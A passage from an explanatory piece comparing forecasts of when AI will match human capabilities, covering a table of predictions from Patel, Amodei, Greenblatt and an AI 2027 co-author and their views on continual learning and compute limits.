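| Patel | June 2025 | Learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person | 2032 |
| *AI 2027* co-author | 2025 | Learn flexibly while in use | End of 2028 |
| Greenblatt | 2025 | Cause extremely rapid change (no precise definition) | About 2032 |
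| Amodei | February 2026 | Match Nobel prizewinners intellectually, use a computer as people do and interact with the physical world | 2027 to early 2029 |

Amodei called his dates a hunch, but he was at least 95 per cent sure that it would happen within ten years. His forecast doesn't depend on solving continual learning, although he thought there was a good chance that it would be solved within a year or two. If AI takes over most office work while its weights stay frozen, he will have been right that existing methods were enough. If models keep passing harder tests while firms keep hiring people for the same jobs, Patel's explanation will look more likely.

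Patel expects a sudden jump in AI's value once it can learn on the job, because a model could combine what all its copies learned in different jobs. He also thinks the chance of a breakthrough in any given year will drop after 2030. The computing power used to train leading models had been growing more than fourfold a year, and he argues that limits on chips, electricity and money will end that growth. If continual learning is still unsolved by then, he thinks the world could stay fairly normal into the 2030s or even the 2040s.
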